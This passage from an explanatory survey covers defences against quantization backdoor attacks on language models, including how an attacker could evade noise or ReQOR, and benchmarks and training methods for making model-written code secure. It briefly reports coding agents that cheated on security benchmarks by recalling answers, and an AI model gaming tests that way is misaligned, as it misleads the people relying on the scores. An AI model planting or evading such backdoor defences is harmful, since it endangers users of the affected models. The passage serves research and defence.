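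Seo and colleagues' own method, ReQOR, keeps the quantized weights unchanged and adds a correction to each layer's output. It runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts. At each layer, it gives the same input z to the full-precision version, f_F, and the quantized version, f_Q, and records the difference between their outputs. It then finds the main directions in which the outputs differ and restores the full-precision output along them. The corrected layer computes f_Q(z) + (f_F(z) − f_Q(z))P, where P keeps only the part of the difference along those directions. The defender doesn't need to know what the attack does.

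The next table gives Seo and colleagues' results for the *Widening the Gap* attack. QuantGuard, another 2026 defence, changes whether individual weights round up or down.

| Defence | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions per layer | 6.9% | 63.6% |
| ReQOR, all observed directions | 0.3% | 64.0% |

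The full version of ReQOR uses a lot of memory. In a separate measurement on four smaller models, it increased their average size from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes. The same models took 9.74 gibibytes at 32 bits per weight, so they would need about 4.87 at 16 bits. A user with that much memory could run the model at 16 bits instead of quantizing it. The version with 32 directions is more practical because it took only 2.90 gibibytes, but it lets a few more attacks through.

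### Attackers who expect a defence

In all of these tests, the researchers applied a defence to an existing attack. A real attacker could read the same papers, add the recommended noise to a model before publishing it, and check whether the harmful behaviour survives.

Some older evidence suggests that noise can fail. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), an early study of quantization attacks on image classifiers, reported that its attacks withstood random changes to the weights. When Yang and colleagues tested that attack on one classifier, noise cut its success rate from 99.7% to 4.9% at 8 bits but left it at 99.2% at 4 bits. Image classifiers are much simpler than LLMs, so these results may not apply to LLMs, but they are a reason not to rely on noise alone.

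ReQOR may have a similar weakness. It learns its correction from harmless prompts, so an attacker might design a model whose layers show little difference on such prompts. Seo and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test this. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the measures they considered against the pruning attack make it harder but don't fully prevent it.

Users who can't run such tests can reduce the risk by getting weights only from a developer they trust and quantizing them with well-known software. Except for the tampered quantization tool, every attack described here requires the victim to start from a model the attacker has altered.

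## Testing whether model-written code is secure

Models often write insecure code even without the kind of tampering that attackers did in the quantization studies. This happens because a program can do everything the user asked for and still carry out a stranger's harmful request.

A website might let visitors download songs. Its backend, the part that runs on the server and answers requests from browsers, adds the requested file name to the location of the music folder and sends back the file there. A request for "hello.mp3" returns /srv/songs/hello.mp3, so the feature works. But in a file path, two dots mean "the folder above". A request for "../customers.db" therefore leads to /srv/songs/../customers.db, or simply /srv/customers.db, and the backend sends the visitor the customer database.

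The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, and the request with the two dots is an exploit, an input that uses that flaw. A few lines of code can fix it by working out the full path and then refusing any request that leads outside the music folder. A programmer who tests the site only with real song names won't notice that those lines are missing.

### How BaxBench checks a program

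*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models leave such flaws when they write whole backends. It has 28 scenarios, including a song server much like the one above, a forum, a shopping cart and a calculator. Each scenario specifies the requests that the backend must handle and the form of its replies. Models build every scenario in 14 frameworks, which are toolkits for writing backends, across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks.

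The researchers run each program in an isolated environment and send it ordinary requests. These functional tests check, for example, that the calculator returns 7 for "1 + 2*3". Because the tests depend only on requests and replies, the same ones work for all 14 frameworks.

Exploits then test whether the program is secure. The easiest way to build the calculator is to pass the visitor's text to "eval", a command that runs any text as code. This gives the right answer to sums, but it also runs any other code a visitor sends. One exploit therefore sends code that creates a file called danger.txt, then looks for that file on the server. Other exploits search the program's database for unprotected passwords. Security experts wrote the exploits, which cover 13 types of vulnerability and an average of 3.3 per scenario.

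Many earlier studies instead used static analysis, in which software scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. Vero and colleagues compared their exploits with Snyk Code, a leading commercial static analysis tool, on 237 working programs written by OpenAI's o1. Snyk missed 64 programs that the exploits had broken into. It also flagged 25 programs that the exploits had not broken into, but 16 of those were false alarms.

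BaxBench has two main scores. The first, pass@1, is the share of programs that pass all the functional tests when the model gets one attempt. The second, sec_pass@1, is the share that pass those tests and also withstand every exploit. A program that is safe only because it does nothing counts toward neither score. If 62 of 100 programs work and exploits succeed on half of those, pass@1 is 62% and sec_pass@1 is 31%.

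In 2025, 62% of o1's programs worked, the most of any model, and 31% both worked and were secure. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of programs that were both working and secure, at 37%, with 61% working. Averaged over the 11 models, exploits succeeded on around half of the working programs. In less popular frameworks, fewer programs worked and a larger share of the working ones were vulnerable. Vero and colleagues concluded that LLMs weren't ready to write production software on their own.

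### Security reminders and newer models

The researchers also tried adding a security reminder to the prompt. A general version told the model to follow security best practices. A detailed version named the vulnerabilities that the exploits would test for, which a real user could rarely do. The table compares Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the original study, with the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) took the Opus figures from BaxBench's public leaderboard in October 2026.

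| Reminder | Sonnet 3.5: working | Sonnet 3.5: working and secure | Opus 4.5: working | Opus 4.5: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 32.9% | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| General | 45.5% | 34.5% | 84.7% | 66.1% |
| Detailed | 41.0% | 35.4% | 80.9% | 68.6% |

The Sonnet figures cover 351 of the 392 tasks. With the detailed reminder, 86% of Sonnet's working programs withstood the exploits, up from 61%, but so many fewer programs worked that the combined score hardly changed. The general reminder helped reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, much more. Opus 4.5, also a reasoning model, gained ten points from it and lost only 1.5 points in working programs, so the reminder is well worth adding for such a model.

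Without a reminder, exploits succeeded on 35% of Opus's working programs and 39% of Sonnet's, so the newer model scored higher mostly because it wrote more programs that work. Models have continued to improve at this. On Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1* (2026), a test of building web applications from scratch, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8% in November 2026.

The security results for 2026 models are less impressive. Farinha ran Claude Opus 4.7 as a coding agent on the 28 scenarios in two Python frameworks, without a reminder. In one framework, 23 programs worked and 16 of those were secure. In the other, 24 worked and 18 of those were secure. The test was small, with one attempt per scenario in each framework, and it used only Python, which models know well.

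The gap between working and secure code is wider on the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which the security company Endor Labs runs on tasks from real software. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for working code and 24.0% for secure code. The software firm Uvik reports that a later entry, Cursor with Claude Fable 5, scored 29.0% for secure code. These percentages aren't directly comparable with BaxBench's because the tasks differ too much.

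### What the tests can miss

A failed exploit doesn't prove that a program is secure, because the attacker may have tried the wrong input or the program may have a type of flaw that no exploit covers. Vero and colleagues therefore describe their security score as an upper bound. Their comparison with Snyk suggested that the bound was fairly tight, since only seven of 237 programs had real flaws that Snyk found and the exploits missed. But Snyk also misses many flaws, so the comparison is weak evidence.

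The functional tests can also reject secure code. Farinha gave models a list of security requirements before they wrote each program. With the list, 18 of 21 working programs from Claude Opus 4.5 withstood the exploits, compared with 17 of 26 without it. The combined score rose by only one program, partly because some of the stricter programs failed the functional tests. One would not start with the 11-character secret key that BaxBench supplies, and another required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1".

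Farinha later changed such values to meet published security standards and retested the programs that Opus 4.7 had written. In one framework, the version with requirements now beat the plain one by 20 programs to 17, and in the other they tied at 19. Because he designed the list himself and chose the changes after seeing the first results, the retest is stronger evidence that the tests were faulty than that the list helps.

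Another problem is that there are only 28 scenarios, and they are public. A new model could be trained on their text and might then do well from memory. Vero and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by not publishing model solutions. Endor Labs has described coding agents that cheated on security benchmarks by recalling answers. It also found a scoring error that passed an agent's code as secure although the code had failed the one test that mattered.

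### Writing new tests automatically

Continuing to add tasks could address both problems, but an expert needs about three hours to write one scenario with its tests and exploits. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which Vero co-wrote, uses LLMs to do most of this work.

GPT-5 first invents a backend that no existing scenario covers and writes its specification. Four models, including GPT-5, each write a program for it. GPT-5 then writes functional tests and runs them on the four programs.

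When a program fails a test, either the program or the test may be wrong. GPT-5 first repairs the programs from their error logs, without access to the tests, so that it can't fit a program to a faulty test. It then compares the results across all four programs, decides whether the test or the program is at fault, and corrects that one. If no program ends up passing every test, the system discards the scenario.

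The exploits need a different check. GPT-5 looks for likely vulnerabilities and writes an exploit for each. To test each exploit, it takes one of the programs and makes a second version, repairing the flaw if the program has it and adding it if not. It works from a description of the flaw, without seeing the exploit. The system keeps the exploit only if it succeeds on the flawed version and fails on the sound one. For the song server, only the sound version would check the path.

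A scenario takes about two hours to produce and costs $3.90 on average. A person then spends about 15 minutes checking it, compared with about three hours to write one by hand.

To check the quality of generated tests, von Arx and colleagues produced new ones for BaxBench's 28 scenarios and ran both the new and original tests on the same programs. The two sets of functional tests gave the same result on 80.9% of the programs. Some of the differences arose because two of BaxBench's tests were wrong and two of its specifications were ambiguous.

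The new exploits flagged more than twice as many programs as the human-written exploits did. But 164 of the 2,227 working programs were flagged only by BaxBench's exploits, mostly because the new ones didn't look for passwords stored as plain text. The researchers checked all 71 new exploits by hand and found only one that was unsound. BaxBench's published security scores are therefore probably too high, and by more than the Snyk comparison suggested.

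The researchers also generated 40 new scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working programs for 83% of these tasks, about the same as on BaxBench, but only 36% were also secure, compared with 60% on BaxBench. On the ten hardest scenarios, the combined score for working and secure code was 25%.

Models that help write a test might have an advantage on it. To check this, von Arx and colleagues built another 40 scenarios with different models. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, and those that had helped build a set showed no consistent advantage on it. The new scenarios are public too, so they may also leak into training data. However, the first 40 cost less than $160 in model fees and would be cheap to replace.

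### Training on secure and insecure pairs

Vero and colleagues recommend that developers make security an explicit goal when they train models. Vero had already tried this with Jingxuan He, his joint first author on *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024). Their method, SafeCoder, trains a model on pairs of programs that do the same job, one secure and one not.

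In one pair, both programs create a key for RSA, a common encryption method. The secure program makes the key 2,048 bits long, the recommended minimum, and the insecure one makes it 1,024. SafeCoder trains the model only on the tokens that differ between the two, which average about 9% of a program. It makes the secure tokens more likely and the insecure ones less likely. If p is the probability that the model gives one of these tokens, the penalty is −log p in the secure program and −log(1 − p) in the insecure one. For example, the penalty for "1024" is 2.3 when its probability is 0.9, and 0.1 when its probability is 0.1.

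The pairs come from code changes recorded on GitHub. A keyword search picks out changes that look like security repairs, and CodeQL, a static analysis tool, checks that they removed a vulnerability. The program before the change becomes the insecure example, and the program after it becomes the secure one. SafeCoder mixes these pairs with ordinary training examples so that the model keeps its other skills.

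Across 60 test scenarios, the share of secure code rose from about 60% to about 90%, while scores on general programming and knowledge tests hardly changed. However, He and colleagues also used CodeQL to judge the results, so a model could have learned to avoid the flaws CodeQL detects while still leaving others. They didn't check whether the programs in the security test worked. BaxBench, which came a year later, checks the same program for both security and whether it works.

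### Teaching a model to consider security unasked

Reasoning models avoid many vulnerabilities in the code they write when reminded to, so they seem to contain security knowledge that they don't otherwise apply. In *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), Vero and his co-authors train such models to reason about security without a reminder.

The researchers start with an existing collection of programming exercises and have an LLM pick out the 1,327 where a careless solution could be vulnerable. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, then solves these exercises. The researchers prompt it to list the types of vulnerability that might apply, draft the program, and revise the draft to remove any vulnerabilities. They then train a smaller model on R1's reasoning and solutions but leave the security instructions out of the prompt, so the smaller model learns to reason this way whenever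 it gets a programming task. Training a model with 32 billion weights cost less than $100.

Telling the teacher exactly which vulnerabilities to avoid made the training less effective. The teacher then skipped the search for possible flaws, so the smaller model had no example of that search to learn from.

The table shows scores before and after training. CWEval tests single functions for both correctness and security, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems unrelated to security.

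| Model | CWEval: working and secure | BaxBench: working and secure | LiveCodeBench: working |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% → 62.2% | 18.4% → 22.0% | 59.4% → 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% → 54.1% | 15.7% → 17.3% | 53.2% → 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% → 37.1% | 7.3% → 9.3% | 52.0% → 45.0% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% → 49.2% | 8.1% → 10.1% | 53.8% → 55.3% |

On LiveCodeBench, two models lost about seven points and two others gained one or two points, for an average loss of about 2.6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding ordinary programming examples to the training might prevent the loss, but they didn't test this.

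The gains on BaxBench are small because these models struggle to write a working backend, even though the researchers first trained them on tasks in BaxBench's format. The share of QwQ's working programs that withstood the exploits rose from 63.6% to 84.2% after the security training, but those figures imply that only about 29% of its programs worked before that training and about 26% afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 70 billion weights, so their results don't show how much the method would help a model like Opus 4.5, whose programs usually work.
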